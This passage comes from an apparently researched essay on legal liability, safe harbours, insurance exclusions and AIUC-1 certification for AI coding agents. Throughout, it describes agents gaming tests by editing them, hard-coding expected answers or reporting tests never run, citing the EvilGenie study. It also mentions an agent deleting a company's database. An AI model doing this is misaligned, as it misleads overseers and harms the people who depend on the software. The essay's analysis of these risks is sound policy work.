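Vendors' clearest new exposure is to consumers who use an agent directly, without a deployer. For example, a coding agent organising someone's files at home might delete years of family photographs, much as the agent in the PocketOS incident deleted a database. The agent would have destroyed the data directly, with no second product involved. If the agent was defective, the vendor would owe compensation even though consumer terms like Anthropic's exclude all damages. The vendor could still argue that the user was partly at fault, perhaps for letting the agent run commands without approval. PocketOS would have no claim under these rules because it is a company and the data belonged to its business.

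People injured by software that an agent wrote could sue the agent's vendor as well as the deployer. This gives vendors more reason to reduce gaming in agents that write software for medical devices or consumer apps. However, the directive doesn't change how vendors' existing contracts treat financial losses that faulty business software causes other companies.

### Which products and which countries

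Whether the new rules apply depends on when a product reached the EU market, not when it caused harm. Article 2(1) originally covered products released "after 9 December 2026", which left out products released that day. Reed Smith reports that a correction moved the cut-off to 8 December. Products released on or before that date stay under the 1985 rules.

An app that went on sale in November 2026 could still come under the new rules if it is later substantially modified, because it would then count as a new product. Under Article 4(18), product safety law determines what is substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change qualifies if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that European product safety law assumes distinct stages in a product's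 life, which fits poorly with AI systems that adapt continuously. A firm whose agent changes its app every day may have similar trouble identifying when the app became a new product.

Member states have until 9 December to adopt national laws, and several will probably be late. In about August 2026, Reed Smith counted:

| Progress by about August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
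| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's bill has since passed the Bundestag, as confirmed by *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition's side. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave the date of the vote as 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new German rules would apply from 9 December. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. Countries that had no published draft in August had the furthest to go, though some may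 have caught up.

If a member state is late to implement the directive, settled EU case law generally prevents claimants from enforcing it against a private company until the state does so. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay. The European Commission can also take the state to court. It usually starts by sending a formal letter that gives the state two months to reply, as it did over other directives in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

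### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It was meant to help people and companies prove claims that national law already allowed, including any for financial loss, and would not have created strict liability.

The proposal would have let courts order providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to disclose evidence. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, that the breach was reasonably likely to be connected with the output, and that the output caused the damage. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only where the court thought the connection would be excessively difficult to prove. *Data Governance for Generative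 and Agentic AI* explains that an agent is high-risk under the EU's AI Act only if its use is on a particular list. Writing invoicing software would not normally be on that list.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would abandon the proposal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025 and attributes it to the lack of any foreseeable agreement between Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the decision in Parliament on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he blamed reluctance in the Council and said the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some aspects of liability.

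Members of Parliament disagree about whether that is enough. In the same debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that its fines punish companies without compensating anyone. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that some members also see gaps in the protection of European businesses.

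Benifei is right, but reviving the proposal would help the wholesaler only modestly. If national law allowed a negligence claim against the AI vendor, the presumption might spare the wholesaler from proving that the vendor's carelessness caused the faulty code. The wholesaler would still have to prove that the vendor was careless, and it would recover its €400,000 only in a country whose tort law covers pure economic loss.

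## The case for liability that depends on a standard of care

Others argue that a company should pay for defective software only if it failed to take reasonable care. If every company involved was careful, whoever suffered the loss bears it. This is ordinary negligence law, but supporters of this approach want to define reasonable care for software in advance, so that companies know what they must do and courts don't have to work it out in each case. The definition can set different duties for vendors and deployers.

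American courts often treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

cost of the precaution < (probability of the loss it would prevent) × (size of the loss)

Suppose that for $500 a year the invoicing firm could stop its agent from editing tests, and that this would remove a 1 per cent annual chance of the wholesaler's $400,000 loss. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of $4,000 a year, so omitting it would be careless. The same risk would not justify paying someone $60,000 a year to reread every line. In a real case nobody would know the probability precisely, particularly for an agent whose behaviour changes with each new model.

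Following common practice does not always meet the standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. A firm could likewise be negligent for letting its agent edit tests, even if most of its competitors do the same.

### The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy

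In its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, the Biden administration called for a law making companies liable for insecure software. It wanted to stop software publishers with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract". It also promised a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they followed specified practices. The plan covered security flaws, which attackers exploit, but not ordinary mistakes like a missing invoice item.

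White House officials met legal scholars in April 2024 and software companies a few weeks later, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*. Industry representatives told the publication that liability would divert effort from improving security and that it was unfair to punish companies for flaws that criminals exploit. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, replied that regulation had not driven carmakers out of business. The officials expected to keep consulting until March 2025, but a new president took office before then.

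President Trump's strategy, published on 6 March 2026, drops the plan. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as a departure from the attempt to shift liability towards software developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) explains that the administration now promises to avoid "costly checklist[s]" and had already reversed an effort to impose stricter security requirements on the government's software suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes six policy areas, none of which includes liability for software.

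### Dempsey's minimum standard and safe harbour

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, worked out what such a law might require. He argues that existing guidance concentrates on how companies develop software, but that liability should start with the finished product. He explained the details in an interview, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024).

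Under his proposal, a company would be almost automatically liable for harm from certain well-known flaws, such as a default password that ships with every copy of a program, or path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program was meant to expose. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would choose the flaws from a list of 934 common weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. For any other flaw, a court would ask whether the company had rejected a reasonable, safer design, as it does in product liability cases. But a company that had followed rigorous development practices would have a safe harbour against claims over flaws that are hard to detect. A flaw would create liability only if someone exploited it and caused actual damage.

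Dempsey prefers this to leaving the standard to the courts because he thinks case-by-case litigation would take decades. Juries also don't give reasons for their verdicts, so when one company loses, others may not learn what to change. He would not simply adopt the *Secure Software Development Framework* of NIST, the US standards agency, because it lets developers define their own risks and then document how they addressed them, so a developer that underestimates the risks can comply and still sell insecure software.

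As with a warranty, a claimant who finds a default password does not have to find out who or what put it there. However, Dempsey's standard would do little for the wholesaler. MITRE's list includes "incorrect calculation", but automatic liability for that would cover almost any arithmetic mistake. In Resilient Cyber's *Software*, Jeff Williams, a software security specialist, objects more broadly that every type of flaw ranges from obvious to extremely complex, so it would be unfair to hold a developer liable for every instance of one.

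*Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) proposes a similar combination of automatic liability for the worst practices and immunity for the best. The immunity would apply separately to each aspect of a program, so a company that encrypted its data properly would still be liable for a careless login system. CISA would revise the lists of worst and best practices every year.

Ohio already has a safe harbour for data breaches. Its Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence to certain lawsuits if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, warns against building a general standard of care on those frameworks. He argues that they permit too wide a range of practices to really standardise anything.

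Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, points out that most proposals focus on what should trigger liability and neglect its consequences. A single missed precaution in a popular program could expose its maker to claims from thousands of businesses. Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest capping the liability of small companies, except for software used mainly in critical infrastructure, though a cap would leave some victims without full compensation.

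### Professional duties

Choi doubts that a central agency can write a standard that keeps up with software. Choi notes that in the 1970s NIST estimated that a new computing standard took three years to develop internally and five with an industry group. The capabilities of coding agents can change several times in one year.

In an earlier article, *Software as a Profession* (2020), Choi proposed treating software developers more like doctors. A court hearing a malpractice case asks whether a doctor followed a practice that competent doctors accept, even if others would have chosen a different treatment. He thinks this standard suits software because experts disagree about the best methods and nobody can guarantee a program without defects. The standard is also more lenient than the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, since a developer who follows accepted practice is generally not liable.

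In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi argued that strict liability suits AI better for now because society does not yet depend on AI as it does on ordinary software. He added that courts could move to a professional or ordinary negligence standard later. His premise about dependence has weakened as businesses have come to rely on AI for much of their programming.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma proposes requiring the engineers who build AI to hold licences, agree on technical standards and discipline members of their profession who break them. An engineer with duties to the public could refuse an employer's instruction to release an unsafe product, much as a structural engineer can refuse to approve an unsafe bridge.

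These proposals would help the wholesaler if courts accepted them, because many American states exempt professional malpractice from the economic loss rule. But courts have mostly refused to treat programmers as professionals. It would also be hard to identify the responsible professional when an agent wrote the code, since the engineer who approved the pull request may have read only a summary and the engineers who trained the model never saw the invoicing program.

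### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has enacted a binding standard for software security. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and devices that connect to another device or a network. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the company that markets the product under its own name. A manufacturer must:

- assess the product's security risks and design it to address them;
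- release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings;
- take care in choosing other people's components, and keep a list of at least the main ones;
- test the product's security regularly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years;
- warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in it.

The Act entered into force in December 2024. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the others will apply from 11 December 2027. Regulators can fine a manufacturer that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

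The manufacturer's legal duties are the same whether an employee or an agent wrote the code, but using an agent can make them harder to meet. The manufacturer must check an open-source library even if the agent added it without telling anyone. The Act also requires "effective" security tests, and a test is not effective if the agent has rewritten it so that the code passes. For most products the manufacturer assesses its own compliance, so it could sign the required declaration in good faith while relying on a falsified report.

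Claude Code and Cursor are probably also products under the Act, because users install them and they connect to the vendor's servers, but the Act doesn't oblige their vendors to prevent gaming in general. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and an agent that miscalculates an invoice and alters the test has not necessarily created one.

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation, but it can support a claim under other laws. Under the new product liability directive, for example, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. German law also allows claims for breaking a statute that protects people in the claimant's position, and these can cover pure economic loss. Courts have yet to settle whether the Act is such a statute. Even if it is, the Act concerns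 security, and the Dutch wholesaler's loss came from bad arithmetic. The Act also generally doesn't cover software that customers use entirely through a website.

### What reasonable care could mean for a coding agent

No regulator appears to have issued a binding rule specifically for coding agents. Some existing rules cover precautions that would be useful when using these agents, but most apply only in particular industries.

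| Precaution | Why it matters with an agent | An existing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent cannot change | The agent can't make a failing test pass by editing it | Apparently none for ordinary business software. In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires independent verification of the most critical code |
| Independent review | Someone else can notice an altered test or code written only to satisfy it | EU rules for financial firms separate those who approve a software change from those who request and implement it |
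| Limited permissions | A mistake can damage fewer systems | The payment card industry's security standard limits access to what each job needs |
| Kept logs | The firm can trace who or what changed a test | The card standard requires 12 months of logs for relevant systems, though not a full record of an agent's work |
| Staged release | The firm can withdraw a faulty version before it reaches everyone | Microsoft requires it of companies in its programme for Windows security products |

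The card standard binds companies through contracts, and Microsoft's rule covers only its partners. NIST's framework recommends testing, review and controlled access to code, but is generally voluntary. A court could still use any of the three as evidence of what a careful company does.

How much care is reasonable depends on what the software does. A firm that makes a puzzle game might reasonably let an agent release small updates alone, while a firm that makes infusion pumps could not. What counts as independent review is also unsettled. If one copy of a model reviews code that another copy wrote, it may miss the same defects. A firm that relied on such a review would have a weaker case than one that used a person or a different model.

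The vendor's duties would differ because the vendor doesn't run the deployer's release process. It could test for gaming before it sells a model, tell customers how often gaming occurs, and offer a setting that locks test files. A deployer that switched off that setting would find it harder to blame the vendor.

Justine Phillips, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie (2026), says companies may need to document how they use AI coding tools so that they can show after a breach that their security was reasonable.

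### The Tea litigation

Tea is an app on which women share warnings about men they might date. In July 2025, intruders obtained about 72,000 images from an unprotected online storage area. About 13,000 of them were selfies and ID photos that users had submitted for verification. A second breach exposed more than a million private messages. Many commentators blamed "vibe coding", which usually means describing a program to an AI and accepting its code with little or no review.

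AI almost certainly did not cause the first breach. Willison, in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, points out that the images came from a storage system that Tea had used before February 2024, when AI tools could not yet build an app like this. Some messages in the second breach dated from the same week, so the age of the code doesn't rule out AI as the cause of that one. But no public evidence ties it to AI-written code, and TheServerSide's *How not to spill the Tea* attributes the app's problems to an inexperienced programmer.

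ComplexDiscovery's *Tea Dating App Breach Reveals Major Data Privacy Gaps* reports that a court consolidated five federal class actions brought by users against Tea. The claims include negligence, breach of contract and violations of privacy laws, according to MLex's *Tea Dating Advice*. A plaintiff would allege vibe coding as evidence of negligence, since it is not a separate legal claim, and argue that a careful company would not have released code that nobody had reviewed. It is unclear whether any of the complaints does so. Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) reports that plaintiffs are supporting their negligence claims with the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair practices. In effect, they are borrowing a standard of care from a statute.

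The users could win without mentioning AI, because leaving identity photographs in unprotected storage is careless no matter who wrote the program. An allegation of vibe coding would matter more if the flaw were subtle and the parties disputed whether a proper review would have found it. The users would then also have to prove that the unreviewed code caused the breach.

MLex's *Tea dating app moves to dismiss amended privacy complaint related to breach* (2026) reports that Tea asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, arguing that the users fear speculative future harm and have suffered no concrete injury. The court does not appear to have published a ruling on that request.

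Other data breach cases show how uncertain such claims are. In October 2024 a federal court in California let consumers pursue a negligence claim against Accellion, the maker of a file transfer program with alleged security flaws. The court found it plausible that the company owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed Consumers Duty of Care* (2024). In May 2026 a Michigan court accepted that employees could sue a staffing company over a ransomware attack, but dismissed their negligence claim for lack of causation, according to Inside Class Actions' *Standing Found but Negligence Fails* (2026).

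### If careful use cannot remove the risk

Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, told Axios that negligence can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But negligence law already existed in 2023, when the White House concluded that software companies had too little reason to make their products secure. One cause was that their contracts disclaimed liability, as AI vendors' contracts also do.

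Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Suppose sensible precautions would reduce serious failures among a vendor's customers from 50 a year to 10. Negligence gives companies a reason to prevent those 40 failures, but if everyone takes the precautions, the victims of the remaining ten receive nothing. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) identified a related weakness. A careful company doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so negligence gives it no reason to use a risky method less often. Under strict liability, a deployer might keep agents away from its most dangerous software.

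American law imposes strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting, that remain highly dangerous even when people take care. Courts would probably not add coding agents to that group, because their use is common and most of the harm is financial. Legislators could still adopt strict liability for particular uses, such as software for medical devices.

Calo's view is more persuasive while many companies still omit cheap precautions. Models also game tests at very different rates, so a deployer can reduce the risk by choosing its agent carefully. Hawthorne's question becomes more important as these precautions spread, because a growing share of the remaining failures will occur without anyone having been careless.

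### Safe harbours and gamed checks

A safe harbour could protect a company whose agent has gamed the checks that earn the protection. Suppose a law gave a delivery company immunity if it tested its robots' software before each release and kept the reports. The company's agent can't make the robot stop within two metres, so it changes the test to allow three. The test passes, the company files the report in good faith, and the robot hits a pedestrian. The company has met the conditions for immunity, so the pedestrian loses a negligence claim that might have succeeded under ordinary law.

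Dempsey would limit the safe harbour to claims over flaws that are hard to detect, but this might not solve the problem, because a gamed test can make an obvious flaw hard to detect. Bambauer and Teplinsky also acknowledge that companies may have little incentive to do more than a safe harbour requires. If the law requires only a passing test, a deployer has a reason to buy the agent that passes most often and little reason to ask how it passes.

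A better rule would protect the tests as well as require them. The law could grant immunity only if the agent had no way to edit the tests, or if a person had approved every change to them. Letting an agent rewrite the tests that decide whether its own code is released could also be added to the list of practices that create automatic liability. Locked tests would not, however, stop an agent from writing code that works only for the tested cases.

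Legislators could go further and withdraw immunity whenever an agent had gamed a check, even if the company could not have known. That would protect the pedestrian's claim but remove much of the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive to companies.

Either the company or an outside tester could verify that the company has met the conditions. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that companies certifying themselves may investigate too little or conceal problems. With a coding agent, even an honest company may certify something false. Bambauer and Teplinsky consider outside testing the most effective method, though probably also the most expensive, and would initially let companies choose either one. An outside tester, whether a government agency or a private certifier, could run its own stopping test on the robot instead of relying on the company's report.

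In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) rejects lawsuits as the means of improving security and instead proposes making companies' development processes more transparent, building on a 2021 executive order about software the government buys. Transparency would help buyers compare suppliers, but a supplier may not know that its agent changed a test and so could not disclose it.

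## The case for insurance and certification

An insurer that covers a deployer may have to pay if the software fails, so it has its own reason to find out whether an agent has changed the tests. Supporters of insurance think insurers could therefore raise the standard of care for coding agents sooner than courts, which have to wait for a dispute, or legislatures, which have enacted little so far.

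Insurers would encourage firms to reduce risk through prices and conditions. A firm that locks its test files might pay a lower premium than one that doesn't, and an insurer could refuse to cover a firm that lets an agent release code unreviewed. Rune Kvist, a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require companies to take certain steps. American fire insurers did something similar when they backed Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment.

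LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* applies the argument to the companies that build the most advanced models. Under many proposals, private organisations would compete to certify these developers, which could choose their own auditors. LawAI would require liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake.

Insurance can also get money to victims faster. A liability insurer can settle a claim without waiting for a court to decide which of several companies was at fault, and can pay a sum that would bankrupt a small deployer. But the insurer generally pays only what its policyholder owes. If the invoicing firm's contract caps its liability at $30,000, the firm's insurer will pay the wholesaler no more than that, and will set the premium accordingly. The wholesaler could try to insure itself against the other $370,000, as United Airlines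 insured itself against computer outages. But such policies usually require an interruption to the business, and a program that keeps running but prints the wrong totals may not count as one.

### Which policy covers defective software

Software businesses usually buy several policies. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, while errors and omissions insurance covers financial loss that a firm's faulty work or product causes its clients. Cyber insurance covers attacks and data breaches, including the policyholder's own costs, and sometimes accidental failures too. The law firm Covington (2023) notes that there is no standard cyber policy.

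The table shows how typical American policies, without any special AI terms, would treat a deployer whose agent wrote the faulty code.

| Loss | General liability | Errors and omissions | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| An infusion pump injures a patient | Usually covered | Usually excluded | Usually excluded |
| A faulty controller spoils a customer's frozen food | Usually covered | Usually excluded | Usually excluded |
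| A clean-up script deletes a customer's records | Usually not covered, because most policies don't count data as tangible property | Usually covered | Depends on whether the policy covers accidents as well as attacks |
| A program leaves items off a customer's invoices | Not covered, because the loss is purely financial | Usually covered, up to what the firm owes | Usually not covered |
| Intruders steal customers' data through a flaw | Usually excluded | Sometimes covered | Usually covered |

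The invoicing firm would therefore claim on its errors and omissions insurance, which would pay for a lawyer and the $30,000 owed to the wholesaler, less any deductible. The firm would probably still have to pay for the $20,000 repair, because these policies usually exclude the cost of correcting the firm's own work.

A company that writes software for infusion pumps could find that neither of its liability policies covers an injured patient's claim. Insurers often exclude professional errors from a technology firm's general liability cover, and bodily injury from its errors and omissions cover, so each insurer could argue that the other should pay. Some insurers sell an extension that covers such claims, but the company has to know to ask for it.

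Other businesses may have no suitable policy. *Affirmative AI Liability Insurance*, a promotional article about an AI policy, points out that many companies lack broad errors and omissions cover, which leaves them exposed to liability for AI systems they develop themselves. This matters more now that a company with no programmers can use an agent to write software for its customers.

Insurers might also dispute whether an agent's mistake is an error they agreed to cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London. According to the report, insurers designed traditional errors and omissions policies for human error, not failures driven by an algorithm. The invoicing firm has a good answer, because its own staff chose the agent and released the program.

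Gaming could cause the firm more trouble if the firm knew about it. Policies commonly exclude problems the policyholder knew about before the cover began. An insurer may also ask on the application form how the company uses AI. A firm that says its agents can't edit tests, when they can, gives the insurer grounds to contest a later claim. Even an honest answer can become out of date before renewal, because companies change their tools often.

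### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, most policies covered some AI losses because nothing in the wording excluded them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with what happened about twenty years ago, when insurers realised that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. Lyons thinks the same is now happening with AI, but faster.

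The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
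- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products a business has sold and work it has completed.

The CG 40 47 exclusion defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including "text, images, audio, video, or code". That would include any coding agent. If a delivery company had this exclusion in its policy and its agent-written software steered a robot into a pedestrian, the insurer could refuse to pay. The pedestrian could still sue the company, but compensation would depend on the company having enough money of its own.

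The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and many American courts interpret those words broadly. Suppose an agent wrote the robot's braking code in March and an employee rewrote half of it in June. The insurer would argue that the injury still arose out of the agent's work. The delivery company would reply that the employee's changes caused it, but might lack the records to prove it.

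The three ISO forms would make little difference to the invoicing firm, because general liability insurance wouldn't cover the wholesaler's financial loss anyway. An exclusion that W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced in 2025 would matter much more. Berkley wrote it for errors and omissions policies, and for policies that protect company directors and people who manage employee benefit plans.

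National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the full wording of this "absolute" exclusion. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It specifically includes products that incorporate AI and a company's failure to have adequate policies or training on AI, so the invoicing firm could not avoid it by describing the problem as poor supervision of the agent.

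Because an alleged use of AI is enough to trigger the exclusion, Berkley might be able to refuse a claim even if a person wrote the faulty line. In a case like Moonwell's, the insurer could rely on the record that named Claude as co-author. A customer suing a business whose policy has this exclusion would have a reason to leave the agent out of the complaint.

### How many policies contain the exclusions

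An approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer puts it in a policy. After ISO drafts a form, an insurer generally has to file it with state regulators, and an underwriter then has to attach it to a customer's policy, often at renewal. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Insurance Journal in July that she was seeing more filings to use the three ISO forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

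In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described AI exclusions as spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. There still seems to be no public figure for the share of policies that contain one, and it is unclear how often Berkley uses its own exclusion.

McMullin expects most lines of insurance to adopt some form of AI exclusion quickly, but she also sees reasons for insurers to hesitate. A policy that excludes AI is less attractive to a business that uses AI for everything, and a competitor could offer to cover the risk for a higher premium. Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that an underwriter who can't exclude a risk might refuse to insure the business at all.

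John Doyle, chief executive of the large insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that where AI is only a new form of an existing risk, it would be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in policies that cover more. But Studer's point applies well to software, where a loss can have several causes. In the invoicing example, an agent wrote the code, an employee approved it, and nobody wrote a second test.

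Doyle also said that there had been very few claims. AI lawsuits in general increased by 137 per cent from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in *Insurance Journal*, but McMullin says most concern matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors. Insurers are therefore excluding losses from agent-written code before they have much experience of paying for them.

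### Policies written for AI

Some insurers are selling separate cover for the risks that others exclude. Armilla, a start-up that also assesses AI models, offers a liability policy backed by Lloyd's underwriters, including Chaucer. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* describes the trigger as damages caused by an AI system failing to perform as intended, for example through critical errors or hallucinations. The policy pays legal costs and liabilities.

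An agent that falsifies a test has arguably failed to perform as intended, so this wording looks promising for the invoicing firm. The firm would want to confirm that the policy covers a coding tool it licenses from someone else, and that it covers a customer's financial loss from the finished program as well as errors in the agent's own answers.

GARP, an association of risk managers, describes a second Armilla product, a performance guarantee that AI vendors can offer their customers with the backing of reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). Such a guarantee could suit gaming better than a liability policy, because the customer would not have to sue anyone or prove that a particular bug caused a loss. A vendor might promise that its agent will alter tests without permission in fewer than one task in 1,000, and pay customers if an agreed evaluation shows a higher rate. No vendor seems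 to have offered such a guarantee.

The reinsurer Munich Re also sells AI insurance, as do its subsidiary HSB and the start-up Testudo. Buyers of specialised policies like these usually learn the limits and exclusions from a broker's quotation, and those terms can matter more than the advertised trigger. A policy with a broad trigger and a $100,000 limit would do little for a deployer that had promised its customers $1 million of protection.

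### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC combines insurance with certification. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it hopes corporate buyers will come to know as well as SOC 2. SOC 2 is a common audit of how a technology company protects its customers' data. Lovable (2026), whose agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions, counts 51 requirements in AIUC-1. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and wider harm to society.

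A company that wants a certificate first fixes any gaps in its controls. AIUC then tests the agent against simulated attacks and failures, and finally an outside auditor examines the evidence, according to Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor. To keep the certificate, the company needs further tests at least every three months and a full audit every year.

Lovable announced on 22 July 2026 that it was the first coding agent platform to earn the AIUC-1 certificate. Cursor had followed by 27 August, when ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) recorded that Cursor had added AIUC-1 to the certificates listed on its security page. Moras says in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that Cursor's agents went through two rounds of tests with several thousand scenarios. The testers checked whether the agents would write insecure code, expose secrets, run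 unsafe commands or delete data, as an agent in Cursor did to PocketOS in April. They used a "representative enterprise configuration", so the results may not hold for a customer that has turned off some safeguards.

Neither company described any test for gaming. Moras says AIUC-1's requirements specific to coding agents cover areas including secrets, secure code, agents' identities and permissions, and connections to outside tools. An agent could meet all of these requirements and still change an invoicing test to expect $75. The code would contain no security flaw, and the agent would have edited only files it was allowed to.

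Two of the general requirements come closer to covering agents that cheat on tests. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must prevent its agent from taking unauthorised actions through its tools, and must have outside experts test this every three months. Such an assessment might reveal that an agent changed tests its deployer had told it not to touch. The standard also requires tests for hallucinated output, which might catch an agent that reports passing tests it never ran. Neither requirement clearly covers an agent that writes code to return the right answer only for the three items in the test.

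A certifier could adapt an existing method to test whether agents cheat. *EvilGenie (2025)* gives agents programming problems that they can easily cheat on by editing the test files or writing in the expected answers. It looks for cheating with hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and another AI model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Codex and Claude Code both cheated explicitly. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, so it could adopt a similar test fairly quickly.

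### Whether certification comes with insurance

The Next Web's *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's* reports that customers who use a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's against the failures AIUC-1 is meant to prevent. If so, a deployer could recover money that its contract with the vendor would not provide. But Lovable did not mention insurance in its own announcement, and neither did Moras. By contrast, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, explicitly linked its insurance to AIUC-1 certification, after 5,835 technical tests.

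It is therefore unclear whether every customer of Lovable and Cursor is covered automatically or whether someone must buy the cover separately. The limits per customer and for all customers together also appear to be unpublished. It is also unclear whether the insurance would pay for gaming. If it covers only the failures that the standard is meant to prevent, and the standard doesn't address gaming, the insurer could say that the wholesaler's loss is outside the policy.

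### AIUC's different roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, tests agents against it, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC fails too many agents, it loses customers for both certificates and insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

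AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Rating agencies did not have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond failed, so AIUC's incentives differ from theirs if it bears a substantial part of the losses.

It is unclear how much of the losses AIUC bears. According to The Next Web, the insurance comes through Lloyd's. If underwriters there pay most of the claims, AIUC has much less to lose than they do. The underwriters could demand stricter tests or withdraw the cover, but they might need several years of claims to discover that the tests had been too easy.

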